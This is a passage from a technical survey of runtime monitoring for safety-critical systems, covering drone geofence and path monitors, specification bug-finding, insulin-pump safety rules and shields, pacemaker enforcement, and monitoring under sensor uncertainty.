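In a second recording, someone pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed backyard, where reflected signals distorted the GPS velocity by up to 1.5 m/s. The monitor reported 113 violations of the GPS rules and another 36 disagreements between GPS and the motion sensors. Many of the 113 had the same cause, such as too few satellites, so the number of alarms is a poor guide to the number of faults. A pilot who received the alarms one by one would have trouble telling what was wrong.

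Checking one sensor against another also needs care because small errors can build up. A simple version of the rule calculates position from acceleration readings and raises an alarm if the result differs from the GPS position by more than half a metre. But if the accelerometer is off by 0.01 m/s², the calculated position is off by half a metre after 10 seconds. The full specification instead compares 10-second averages of quantities based on speed and acceleration, which also smooths out noise.

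Schirmer reports that the FPGA monitor later flew aboard superARTIS. The flight showed that the monitor can run on the aircraft with guaranteed limits on memory and computing time. The replays are still more informative about detection because they include counts.

In another flight, Schirmer's team monitored whether a drone followed its planned path. The drone had to stay within 10 metres of the route and pass within 5 metres of each of ten waypoints, in order, with 30 seconds allowed for each. It stayed close enough to the route until it turned for home after the mission, but it reached waypoint 4 late and never came within 5 metres of waypoint 9, the last one. A monitor that checked only the distance from the route would have missed both failures. Schirmer concludes that the monitor worked as intended, which seems fair, although the team tested it on a single simple flight.

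*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a project in which DLR also worked with Volocopter, a maker of electric aircraft, to flight-test the estimate of the time left before the aircraft reaches the fence. The monitor sent its results to the remote pilot's ground station, and the pilot decided what to do. Automatic responses were left as a next step. The flight test is therefore evidence that a monitor can inform a pilot, while the evidence on automatically ending a flight comes from Schirmer's simulations.

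### Checking a neural network that looks for people

The neural network that helps a delivery drone choose a landing place also has to recognise people on the ground. One precaution is to monitor the network's operational design domain, meaning the conditions it was designed for, and to use the network only in those conditions. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) apply this approach with future air taxis in mind in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. According to *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023), flight tests indicate that such monitoring can support both performance and safety. However, the network can also make mistakes inside its domain, which this monitoring won't detect.

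The DLR team therefore also checked the network's output. They flew a six-rotor drone over a training site built from containers, with mannequins in place of people. The network examined camera images about three times a second and drew a box around each person it found. A conventional algorithm searched the lidar's depth images for compact shapes, or "blobs", about twenty times a second. The monitor accepted a box only if a blob detected within the last 200 milliseconds lay inside it. Otherwise, it marked the box as a false detection.

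Schirmer shows one scene in which the monitor confirmed two correct boxes and another in which it rejected a false one. This supports the claim that the check can remove false detections, but two scenes don't show how often it succeeds.

False detections are also the less dangerous error during a landing, since they may make the drone avoid a free spot. Missing a person is worse, and the monitor can't catch that because it checks only the boxes that the network draws. If the lidar algorithm fails to pick out someone lying flat on the ground, the monitor will even reject a correct box for that person. A safer design would treat an unexplained blob as a possible person, but it would abort more landings.

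The monitor itself works reliably only within a certain range of altitudes. The camera and lidar images overlap only partly, and the formula that matches their coordinates is valid only in that range. Outside it, the monitor compares the wrong parts of the two images, so it needs an altitude check before its results can be trusted.

### Safeguard, Copilot and R2U2

NASA's Safeguard also enforces geofences, but its developers wrote the monitoring code by hand and then formally verified the algorithms, the code and the underlying mathematics. This gives strong assurance for a fixed task. Schirmer objects that the proof becomes harder as the alarm conditions become more complex, whereas a generated monitor requires only a new specification.

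Copilot, a language developed for NASA, resembles RTLola. Engineers write stream equations, and the software translates them into C programs with constant memory use and running time. R2U2 uses a temporal logic in which every operator has a time limit counted in steps, such as "land within 10 steps". It combines the verdicts with a Bayesian network, which calculates how probable different faults are. Its logic works with true-or-false statements, so other code has to convert the sensor readings first, whereas RTLola can do the arithmetic within the specification.

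| System | How engineers write the rules | Where it runs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTLola | Stream equations | Software or FPGA | Log replays, simulations and flight tests at DLR |
| Safeguard | Code written by hand | Independent unit on the drone | Formal verification of algorithms, code and mathematics |
| Copilot | Stream equations | C program on an embedded processor | Monitoring of whether airspeed sensors agree |
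| R2U2 | Temporal logic and a Bayesian network | Separate hardware, including FPGAs | Use on unmanned aircraft |

The evidence in the last column comes from different aircraft and different rules, so it can't show which system misses the fewest violations. Safeguard's proofs are hard to improve on for a fixed boundary. A team whose rules change with every mission would benefit more from a specification language.

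Bad data can mislead any of these monitors, even one that runs on independent hardware. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, point out that most stream-based tools, including Copilot, don't explicitly account for sensor uncertainty and may give verdicts that seem more certain than they are. They use an extension of RTLola that does account for it, which they tested on a simulated robot arm.

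### Bugs in the specifications

A monitor generated from a specification reproduces every mistake in it. Adolf and colleagues called writing specifications "extremely difficult and expensive", though they considered the benefits immense. Schirmer and colleagues later built SpecVerifier, a tool to find mistakes in specifications before flight.

The engineer adds two kinds of statement to a specification. Assumptions describe the inputs, for example "fuel never increases during the flight". Assertions describe what the monitor must guarantee, for example "the monitor never calls for braking and a parachute at the same time". SpecVerifier then uses an automatic solver to search for inputs that satisfy the assumptions but break an assertion. It checks the start of a run, where default values stand in for missing data, and then checks whether assertions that held at earlier readings must also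 hold at the next. If SpecVerifier accepts the specification, the assertions hold for runs of any length that satisfy the assumptions, but it sometimes rejects a correct specification.

Schirmer and colleagues tried SpecVerifier on ten specifications based on interviews with DLR engineers. The people who wrote the specifications had tested them with flight logs and simulations and believed they were correct. Four contained a total of six errors: two wrong default values, a division by zero, a missing absolute value, a missing condition and a faulty threshold comparison. Schirmer writes that these errors would have led to undetected failures.

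The fuel monitor is the clearest case. It was meant to warn the operator when the tank fell below 50%, 25% and 10%, but its formula calculated the fuel used instead of the fuel remaining. With a full tank, the result is 0%, so all three warnings appear at take-off. With 5% of the fuel left, the result is 95%, which triggers no warning. Each warning is shown only when its condition first becomes true, so the operator would see no more warnings as the tank ran dry.

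One of the wrong default values affected a check for frozen sensors, which raises an alarm when six acceleration readings in a row are identical. At the start of a flight there are no earlier readings, so the specification used zeros instead. If the first real reading was exactly zero, the monitor immediately reported a frozen sensor. This would rarely happen, so tests could easily miss it, but a false alarm at the wrong moment might trigger an emergency procedure.

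SpecVerifier found an ambiguity in a fifth specification. The monitor was supposed to choose between a laser and an optical sensor by calculating how much to trust each one. It selected any sensor with a trust level of at least 50%, so if both had exactly 50%, it selected both. The usual solution is to give one of them priority.

The assumptions may fail during a flight, so the team also generated monitors that check them on board. These monitors evaluate an assertion only after a related assumption has failed. In tests on logs where the assumptions always held, this reduced computing time by up to 64% compared with checking everything. When every reading broke an assumption, computing time increased by up to 34%.

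SpecVerifier can find only mistakes that contradict an assertion. It caught the fuel error because an engineer had written an assertion that a fuel level, once reached, must stay reached. The faulty formula violated this by switching the warnings off again as the tank emptied.

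## How can a medical device be monitored when patients differ?

Unlike a geofence monitor, which can apply the same boundary to every drone, an insulin monitor needs thresholds set for each patient, because an amount of active insulin that one person needs may push another person's glucose dangerously low. These thresholds can't be found by deliberately giving patients overdoses.

### How an automated insulin system works

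People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood. In an artificial pancreas, a sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level, a controller calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little causes high blood glucose, which damages tissue and is fatal in extreme cases.

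Artificial pancreas systems differ in how much they automate. The simplest only reduce or stop insulin when glucose is low, as Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*. Others also raise the dose when glucose is high, and the most automated ones steer glucose towards a target. In "hybrid" versions, the patient still has to report meals to the system.

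Delay makes all of these systems hard to monitor. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints* that insulin from under the skin reaches the blood more slowly than glucose from a meal, and cannot be removed once delivered. If a controller keeps responding to a high reading, the doses add up and can push glucose too low hours later. A monitor therefore has to consider the insulin on board (delivered but still active) as well as the latest command.

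No sensor in these systems measures insulin on board, so the software estimates it. Bertachi and colleagues use a model with two compartments. A dose enters the first, moves to the second at a rate K, and leaves the second at the same rate. For a single dose of D units, this gives:

*insulin on board after t minutes = D × (1 + Kt) × e^(−Kt)*

If K is 0.02 per minute, 66% of a dose is still active after one hour and 31% after two. A patient who receives 3 units at noon and another 3 at one o'clock then has 5 units active. A monitor that checked each command separately would not detect this total, because each dose is ordinary on its own.

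Patients also react very differently to the same error. Zhou and colleagues injected the same set of faults into a simulated insulin controller for ten virtual patients. The share of runs that became hazardous ranged from 6.7% for one patient to 92.4% for another.

One way to allow for this is to derive a limit from the patient's existing prescription. Bertachi and colleagues calculate how much insulin on board the patient would have from their usual background infusion alone, and let the controller exceed it by 30% during the day and 10% at night. For someone who receives 1 unit an hour, with K again at 0.02, the limits are about 2.2 and 1.8 units. When the estimate exceeds the limit, the software raises the controller's glucose target, which reduces the dose. After a meal, the limit can rise for a while if glucose stays high. In simulations, this method reduced the time patients spent with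 low glucose. But between meals the limit does not account for whether glucose is rising or falling, which also affects the right dose.

### From hazards to twelve rules

The rule against adding insulin when glucose is low and falling is one of twelve in the monitor that Zhou and colleagues published in 2021. They derived the rules by working backwards from harm:

1. They named the accidents to prevent, which are the medical complications of low and high glucose.
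2. They named the hazards that lead to these accidents: too much insulin and too little.
3. They chose four quantities to describe the patient's situation: glucose, its rate of change, insulin on board, and its rate of change.
4. They combined these situations with the four possible commands (increase, decrease, stop or keep the dose) and marked the combinations that could lead to a hazard.

Each marked combination became an STL rule. The twelve rules fall into six groups:

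| Situation | Rule | Number of rules | Hazard if broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose above target, little insulin on board | Do not decrease | 5 | Too little insulin |
| Glucose above target, little insulin on board | Do not stop | 1 | Too little insulin |
| Glucose above target and rising, little insulin on board and no more building up | Do not keep the same dose | 1 | Too little insulin |
| Glucose below target and falling, much insulin on board | Do not increase | 3 | Too much insulin |
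| Glucose below target and falling, much insulin on board and not declining | Do not keep the same dose | 1 | Too much insulin |
| Glucose below a minimum | Stop | 1 | Too much insulin |

Rules within a group differ in the direction in which glucose or insulin on board is changing. "Little", "much" and "minimum" stand for thresholds whose values Zhou and colleagues left open at this stage, so clinicians can agree on the structure of the rules before anyone knows the numbers.

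The first rule in the table's first group is:

*always (glucose is above target and rising, and insulin on board is falling and below β → the command is not "decrease insulin")*

In plain words, if glucose is too high and still climbing, and the insulin already in the body is running out, do not cut the dose. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL, and glucose has been rising and insulin on board falling since before three o'clock. The same trace then gives different verdicts for a patient whose β is 1.5 units and one whose β is 0.9:

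| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin on board (units) | Command | β = 1.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 126 | 1.8 | keep | rule holds | rule holds |
| 03:05 | 133 | 1.6 | decrease | rule holds | rule holds |
| 03:10 | 141 | 1.4 | decrease | violated | rule holds |

The second patient might be more sensitive to insulin, so 1.4 units are still enough to lower glucose. That amount is too little for the first patient, and cutting the dose at 03:10 would let glucose climb further.

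### Learning the thresholds from faults

To find each patient's thresholds, Zhou and colleagues needed records of runs that went wrong. They produced these records by fault injection, deliberately corrupting a system to see how it reacts. Their software set the controller's variables to zero, froze them, forced them to their highest or lowest allowed value, or added or subtracted an amount. These changes imitate software faults and hacking.

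The experiments used 20 virtual patients, ten in each of two simulators. Glucosym ran with OpenAPS, an open-source controller. The UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted for testing before clinical trials, ran with a different controller. Each run covered about 12 hours in five-minute steps, like a night after dinner, and started from one of seven glucose values between 80 and 200 mg/dL. There were 882 fault injections per patient, for a total of 17,640 runs and about 2.6 million samples. Glucose became hazardous in 34% of the runs on Glucosym and 39% on UVA-Padova.

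Suppose that in three hazardous runs the controller increased the dose when insulin on board was 2.1, 2.6 and 3.4 units. A rule that forbids dose increases when insulin on board is above β units would block all three only if β is below 2.1. A β of 0.5 would block them too, but it would also forbid many harmless commands. The best choice is therefore just under 2.1. Ordinary curve fitting, which minimises the squared error, would put β at the average of 2.7 and miss two of the three hazards.

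Zhou and colleagues therefore used a lopsided penalty. If r is the amount by which the measured value exceeds β, the penalty is:

*e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r))*

The penalty is about 0.5 at r = 1 and about 1.6 at r = −1, so a threshold that lets a hazardous command through gets a larger penalty than one that is equally far off on the cautious side. The learning procedure also requires r to be at least zero for every hazardous run.

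The measured benefit of personal thresholds depends on whether one counts individual samples or early warnings. For three patients, Zhou and colleagues compared personal thresholds with shared ones learned from a random 70% of the patients. When hazards were counted sample by sample, the monitor missed 21 to 28% of them with shared thresholds and at most 2% with personal ones. But it still warned before the hazard 95 to 97% of the time with shared thresholds, compared with almost 100% with personal ones. Shared thresholds would therefore be a reasonable start for a new patient, whose own data take several days to collect.

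### How it compared with a fixed range

One alternative is a fixed rule that glucose must stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the usual clinical range. This rule needs no learning and is easy to explain, but it checks the result of past doses, so it can't flag a bad command until glucose has left the range. For example, if the pump adds insulin when glucose is at 97 mg/dL and falling, the rule is still satisfied.

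Zhou and colleagues compared their monitor with one based on medical guidelines, which combined this range with limits on how fast glucose may change and how long it may stay at extreme values. They also tested a monitor that used a standard model of the body to predict the next glucose value and raised an alarm if it fell outside the range. Counted by sample, the results were:

| Simulator | Monitor | False alarms | Missed hazards |
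|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym | Guideline rules | 2% | 32% |
| Glucosym | Prediction from a standard model | 2% | 33% |
| Glucosym | Twelve rules with learned thresholds | under 1% | under 1% |
| UVA-Padova | Guideline rules | 99% | 0% |
| UVA-Padova | Prediction from a standard model | 1% | under 1% |
| UVA-Padova | Twelve rules with learned thresholds | under 1% | 2% |

The guideline monitor raised an alarm almost constantly on UVA-Padova, so the fact that it missed nothing is no evidence that it works well. The range of 70 to 180 alone might not do so badly, because any of the additional limits could have set off the alarms. The prediction monitor did about as well as the learned rules on one simulator and far worse on the other.

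The false-alarm rate looks worse when counted by run. Among runs that never became hazardous, the learned monitor raised an alarm in 12% on Glucosym and 10% on UVA-Padova. On a real device, false alarms at this rate might wake a patient every eight to ten nights. However, all of these runs contained an injected fault, so some of the alarms probably responded to a wrong command that happened to do no harm. A patient whose controller works properly might get fewer false alarms.

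The monitor with learned rules warned of hazards about two hours ahead on average, at least 1.6 hours earlier than the guideline and prediction monitors. Zhou and colleagues then let each monitor correct the dose. The software stopped the pump when there was too much insulin and gave a fixed maximum dose when there was too little. The learned rules prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones through needless corrections, while the prediction monitor prevented 4.3% and caused 123. A decision tree, a simple machine-learning method, gave the longest warning but prevented only 40% and caused 227 new hazards.

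Even a monitor that recognised almost every hazard two hours ahead could therefore prevent only about half of them. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the hardware, since a pump can stop adding insulin but can't remove what it has already delivered. They also used the same fixed corrective doses for every monitor to make the comparison fair, and a dose suited to the patient's situation might work better.

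The evaluation took place entirely in simulation, and the virtual patients neither ate nor exercised. Meals are one of the largest disturbances a real system faces. The assumption that sensor readings are sound also matters, because a sensor that reads too high will make both the controller and the monitor overestimate how much insulin the patient needs. Finally, the tests used the same kinds of fault from which the monitor had learned its thresholds, and each fault occurred once per run.

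*A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop* (Beneyto, Puig and colleagues, 2021) addresses one of these gaps, errors by the patient such as forgetting to announce a meal. The monitor runs several models of the body side by side, including one for resting, one for meals and one for exercise, and each predicts a range for the next glucose reading. The monitor flags an unannounced meal if the resting model no longer fits, glucose is above 160 mg/dL and it has been rising for half an hour. If the patient did announce a meal but the meal model doesn't fit within 15 minutes, the monitor reports that the meal estimate was probably wrong. Beneyto and colleagues also tested their method only in simulation.

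### Learned controllers and patients they have never seen

Researchers have since turned to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. "Safe" versions also learn to keep a measure of harm below a limit for the patients in the training data. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested whether harm also stayed below the limit for other patients.

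Researchers trained eight algorithms in a simulator where the software recommends insulin doses and meals. Each controller learned on one virtual patient and then treated nine others of the same age group and diabetes type for a week. The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. With CPO, a common safe-learning algorithm, time in range fell from 87% on the training patient to 77% on the new ones. With another, PPO-Lag, it fell from 85% to 75%. Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points. The eighth, PCPO, had failed to learn the task even for its training patient.

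Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a component that screens the controller's actions before the system carries them out. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the insulin doses that the controller rates most highly and pairs each with every possible meal size.
2. It forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair.
3. It penalises every pair whose forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold.
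4. The system chooses an action using the adjusted probabilities.

The penalty makes an action unlikely but not impossible. If two actions are equally probable and one receives the smallest penalty used in the main tests, its probability drops from 50% to 0.7%.

The shield adapts to the patient through its forecasting model, which combines several learned patterns of glucose change using weights fitted to the patient's recent readings. It therefore needs no retraining or faulty runs for a new patient, unlike Zhou and colleagues' method. But fitting the weights to each patient reduced the forecast error by only 1 to 10% compared with using one set of weights for everyone with the same type of diabetes.

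The summary of the study reports gains in time in range of "13-14%" for strong algorithms. These are percentage points, and they apply only to patients with type 2 diabetes who use a pump:

| Patients | Gain with CPO (points) | Gain with PPO-Lag (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 with pump | 13.5 | 14.2 |
| Type 1 | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without pump | 5.2 | 4.5 |

The first group gains more than three hours in range a day. Type 1 patients, who depend most on such systems, gain between one and two hours. The shield did little for PCPO because it can only select from the controller's candidate actions.

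Time in range also treats a low reading and a high one as equally bad, although low glucose is the more immediate danger. Kwon and colleagues compared their shield with one using fixed rules modelled on commercial pumps, such as withholding doses when glucose is below 100 and falling. For type 1 patients, the frequencies of low and high glucose were:

| Controller | Shield | Low glucose | High glucose |
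|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | none | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO | fixed rules | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO | predictive | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag | none | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag | fixed rules | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag | predictive | 4.0% | 2.4% |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the predictive shield is better overall, and it does score better on their combined risk index. But the fixed rules prevented more low-glucose events with both controllers, so a designer who cared mainly about preventing those events would have a reason to keep the fixed rules or combine the two approaches.

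### Why the predictive check pauses between 60 and 80

Clinicians count glucose below 70 mg/dL as low. The shield uses a threshold of 80, which leaves a margin of 10 for forecasting errors. If there is, say, a 95% chance that the forecast is at most 10 mg/dL too high, then an action that passes the check has at least a 95% chance of keeping glucose above 70.

When the current reading is between 60 and 80, the shield turns this check off and relies on the controller. Kwon and colleagues explain that near the boundary, small amounts of noise made the shield overreact and repeatedly recommend emergency carbohydrates. The check would also fail every action at a reading of 75, including the best one, because it uses the lowest value from the present onwards. Below 60, a fixed rule takes over, blocking insulin and recommending carbohydrates without needing a forecast.

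This solves the instability but leaves a weakness, because glucose between 60 and 70 is already too low. In the experiments, the simulator itself rejected any insulin dose when the reading was below 70. A real system would need the same safeguard.

The margin of 10 mg/dL may also be too small for some patients. The average forecast error was under 3 mg/dL on the main evaluation data, but in a separate test on unseen patients it ranged from about 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1. For those children, the forecast could easily be wrong by more than the margin, so the probability of glucose staying above 70 mg/dL could be much lower than a designer intended.

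Forecasting many actions at every step takes a lot of computation. A test that took CPO about 11 seconds without a shield took 346 seconds with the predictive shield and 34 with the fixed rules. With PPO-Lag, the time rose from about 11 to 434 seconds. This may still be fast enough, since the controller has five minutes for each decision, but Kwon and colleagues measured these times on servers rather than a wearable device. They also warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong.

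A third approach is to design for a whole range of patients. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller with a proof that glucose stays within set limits for every patient whose characteristics lie in a given range and for every meal up to a maximum size. The proof requires that, at the upper glucose limit, the available insulin can outweigh the effect of the largest meal. At the lower limit, where the pump has already stopped, the body must be able to raise glucose despite the insulin still active. The wider the range of patients, the harder it is to meet both conditions. The proof uses a simple three-variable model of the body, and Singh and colleagues tested the controller only in simulation. A monitor could check whether a patient still fits the assumed range, but it would have to infer this from glucose readings.

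### Why timing rules for pacemakers are easier

A pacemaker senses the heart's natural beats and sends an electrical pulse when one is missing. A typical rule is that after a beat in the upper chambers, a beat in the lower chambers must follow within a set time, such as 150 milliseconds, whether it is natural or triggered by the device. Doctors adjust these intervals for each patient, but after that a monitor needs only a clock and a list of events. Pulses also take effect almost immediately, and their effects don't build up the way those of insulin doses do.

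Engineers can write such rules as timed automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states and clocks that measure how long ago something happened. *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* (2018) notes that timed automata can capture most of the heart's timing behaviour, and describes such a model of the heart that Jiang and colleagues built to verify pacemakers.

Because the rules are so clear, software can enforce them as well as check them. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, developed a method for programs that read inputs and produce outputs in regular steps. Their enforcer sits between the program and its surroundings. In each step it checks the inputs and corrects them if necessary, lets the program react, and then does the same with the outputs. It must meet three main requirements:

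- The corrected sequence always satisfies the rule.
- The enforcer changes nothing if the program already complies.
- The enforcer responds within the same step, without delaying or dropping anything.

Earlier enforcers did not meet the last requirement, because they could stop the program or hold back an event until it was safe. Neither is acceptable when a patient's heart needs a pulse. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues later applied enforcement to the timing rules of pacemakers.

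An enforcer that applies the 150-millisecond rule in steps of 10 milliseconds would start a clock when it detects a beat in the upper chambers. If a natural beat follows in the lower chambers after 120 milliseconds, the enforcer stops the clock and changes nothing. If 150 milliseconds pass without a beat in the lower chambers and the pacemaker's output is still "no pulse", the enforcer changes that output to "pulse" in the same step.

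This works only if the rules always permit at least one output. If one rule required a pulse within 1,000 milliseconds of the last beat and another forbade any pulse for the first 1,100, no output would satisfy both. Engineers can search for such conflicts before anyone implants the device. They can't check rules for insulin dosing with equal confidence, because whether a dose is safe depends on how the patient's body will respond over the following hours.

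*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) extends enforcement to quantities that change continuously. In its example, a car's faulty cruise control accelerates towards the vehicle ahead. The enforcer uses equations of motion to calculate when the car would leave the safe region, and inserts a command to slow down just before then, even if that falls between two regular steps. Such an enforcer for insulin would need equations for the patient's glucose, which differ from person to person and are much less certain than those for a car.

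### What regulators require

In 2016, according to Blauw and colleagues, the FDA placed artificial pancreas systems in class III, its highest risk category. Developers had to show that a system was safe and effective for its intended use. This generally required clinical studies, which they needed separate permission to start. The system was not supposed to increase the number of severe episodes of low or high glucose. Zhou and colleagues report that the FDA also recommended that systems limit the risks from wrong sensor readings and wrong doses, and that developers simulate such errors. Their fault injections are one way to simulate them.

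The approval process also included risk management, for which the international standard is ISO 14971. Developers have to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and check that the controls work. But Blauw and colleagues found that the FDA's 2012 guidance covered how to demonstrate safety and not the design choices that make such a system safe, so developers had to choose the safeguards themselves.

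In December 2019 the FDA added an easier route. It authorised Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ controller in class II, the middle risk category, and opened that class to similar controllers that work with compatible sensors and pumps.

There is no public evidence that any insulin system on the market uses a monitor generated from a formal specification, though a manufacturer might use one without disclosing it. Engineers could easily write the fixed low-glucose rules of commercial pumps in STL. Zhou and colleagues, who use personal thresholds, have not even tested their safeguards on real patients, and neither have Kwon and colleagues.

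## What can a monitor conclude from noisy or incomplete readings?

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s measures a gap of 50 metres to the car ahead, and its sensors show only that the front car's speed is between 23 and 27 m/s. The safe-distance formula used for German traffic law, with a reaction time of 1 second and both cars braking at 8 m/s², gives a required gap of about 53 metres if the front car is travelling at 23 m/s and about 41 metres if it is travelling at 27 m/s. The measured gap therefore satisfies the rule at some of the possible speeds and violates it at others, so the correct verdict is "unknown".

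A monitor that used the middle speed, 25 m/s, would calculate a required gap of 47 metres and report "satisfied" with 3 metres to spare. That verdict is wrong if the front car is slower than about 24.1 m/s.

Waiting may not resolve this kind of "unknown", unlike the kind that arises because a run isn't over yet. If a rule has a deadline, the monitor can reach a verdict once the deadline passes. But if it never gets better information about the front car's speed at this moment, it can never determine whether the gap was safe.

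### Carrying every possible state

In the set-based approach, the monitor keeps every state that is consistent with the readings and gives a definite verdict only if all those states lead to the same one. Bollig similarly describes monitoring as a question of what an observer can know from its observations. If a better reading narrows the front car's speed to between 25 and 27 m/s, the required gap is between 41 and 47 metres. A 50-metre gap satisfies the rule at every speed in that range, so the verdict becomes "satisfied".

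A method that needs less computation keeps only a verdict for each predicate and combines the verdicts. *Property-Directed Verified Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2020) does this with the truth values true, false and unknown. "True and unknown" is unknown, and so is "false or unknown". This method loses the connections between predicates. "The front car is faster than 25 m/s, or it is not" is true at every speed, but the method combines two unknowns and returns "unknown".

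Calculating with ranges causes a similar loss. Suppose the gap sensor reads 50 metres and then, a second later, 49 metres, with each reading off by up to 1 metre. If the monitor subtracts one range from the other, it concludes that the gap may have shrunk by up to 3 metres or grown by up to 1. But much of a sensor's error is often a constant offset, which cancels out in the subtraction. If the offset accounts for up to 0.8 metres of the error and random noise for up to 0.2, the gap must have shrunk by between 0.6 and 1.4 metres.

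To use this, the monitor has to track which errors the readings share. RLola, an extension of the drone-monitoring language RTLola, gives each error a symbol for an unknown number between −1 and 1. The first reading becomes 50 + 0.8Δ + 0.2ε₁ and the second becomes 49 + 0.8Δ + 0.2ε₂. When the monitor subtracts one from the other, the shared Δ term cancels, leaving only the terms for the independent errors ε₁ and ε₂.

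### Why the sets grow, and what reduction does

*Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the computational burden of this bookkeeping with an industrial robot that must stay out of part of a factory. The robot works out its position by adding up measured accelerations. Nothing corrects the accumulated error, so the range of possible positions widens over time. Each reading also adds a symbol for its random error to the formula for the position. At ten readings a second, the formula contains about 600 of these symbols after one minute, and no onboard computer can handle a formula that keeps growing indefinitely.

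Each error symbol can shift the robot's position along one direction, up to a certain distance. All the combinations of these shifts form a symmetrical shape called a zonotope, which is a polygon on a flat map. In a step called reduction, the monitor limits memory use by replacing the zonotope with a slightly larger one that needs fewer symbols.

Suppose a single error could move the robot by up to 1 metre east and 1 metre north at once, or by the same distances west and south. The possible positions form a diagonal line. If the monitor replaces the line with the square around it, it adds a south-east corner that the robot can't have reached, and a rule that forbids this corner will cause a false alarm. Reduction never removes a possible position, though, so it can't hide a violation.

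RLola also lets engineers decide how to treat "unknown" by requesting an alarm when more than a chosen share of the range lies beyond the limit. In the car example, about a quarter of the range of required gaps lies above 50 metres, so a 1% setting triggers an alarm and a 50% setting doesn't. The share is not a probability, because the set doesn't show which speeds are more likely. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that the reduced monitor raises every alarm the exact one would at settings up to 50%, and no extra ones at settings of 50% or more.

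In simulated runs of the factory robot, the three best reduction methods caused false alarms in about 2.5 to 2.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for drawing a box around the set. Every method took less than 100 microseconds per reading.

The best method depends on the machine, and even on the moment. Krsmanović and colleagues simulated a robot arm with five joints and compared fixed reduction methods with software that chooses among four methods during the run:

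| How the monitor reduces its set | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Always Scott's method | 39.7% |
| Always Combastel's method (the best fixed choice) | 29.7% |
| Whichever method is best for the current step | 2.0% |
| Whichever is best over five predicted steps | 1.8% |
| Three small neural networks vote, with planning if they disagree | 1.8% |

Scott's method followed the exact set most closely on the factory robot, but it did poorly by itself on the arm because it needs a matrix inversion that often fails in longer runs. Yet the adaptive monitors chose it about 85% of the time. Krsmanović and colleagues suspect that occasionally using another method puts the set in a form that suits Scott's method.

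Switching methods without looking ahead gives most of the improvement, since looking ahead reduces false alarms only from 2.0% to 1.8%. Looking ahead also limits the monitor to about ten readings a second on a Raspberry Pi 5, whereas the neural networks add very little delay. The networks can choose only among sound methods, so a bad choice causes more false alarms but no missed violations. The team found no missed violations in about 700,000 monitored events. These results use a monitor without reduction as the reference, so they measure the errors that reduction adds, not how often noise itself leaves the verdict open.

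Noise sometimes prevents a monitor from reaching a verdict. Finkbeiner and colleagues also monitored a recorded test drive to check whether it met the legal conditions for a car-emissions test. They varied the share of uncertain readings and the size of the errors, each from 1 to 20%. With some combinations, the monitor could no longer establish that the drive was valid. The drive was already close to violating the conditions, so there was little margin for error.

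### Lost, repeated and misordered readings

Readings can also go missing. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer distinguish four faults in the channel between a system and its monitor: it can lose a reading, repeat one, deliver two in the wrong order or corrupt one. They ask which rules a monitor can still check reliably despite these faults.

For the rule "the drone never leaves its permitted area", repeated readings don't affect the verdict, and neither does the order of the readings once all have arrived. If some are missing, an alarm is still correct, but the absence of an alarm no longer shows that the drone stayed inside. Order matters for the rule "the parachute opens only after the motors stop", because two swapped messages can make a correct emergency landing look like a violation. Under either rule, corrupted readings can cause both false alarms and missed violations.

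Assumptions about the system can fill part of a gap in the data. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) presents a method that lets engineers state such assumptions alongside the rule, and tests it on emissions software and heart-rate monitoring. Suppose the front car was last doing between 25 and 27 m/s, and half a second passes without a speed reading. If the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s² and accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², its speed is now between 21 and 28.5 m/s. The required gap is then between 35 and 59 metres, so the verdict for a 50-metre gap returns to "unknown".

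A new reading shrinks the set again. If it puts the speed between 26 and 30 m/s, only speeds from 26 to 28.5 m/s fit both the reading and the assumption. This range is narrower than either gives alone, and the verdict is "satisfied" again.

### Keeping a belief over hidden states

A set of possible states does not include how likely each state is. If all speeds between 23 and 27 m/s are equally likely, the probability that the 50-metre gap is too short is 27%. If the speed instead follows a normal distribution around 25 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.7 m/s, the probability is about 10%. Given the distribution, a monitor can report this probability instead of "unknown".

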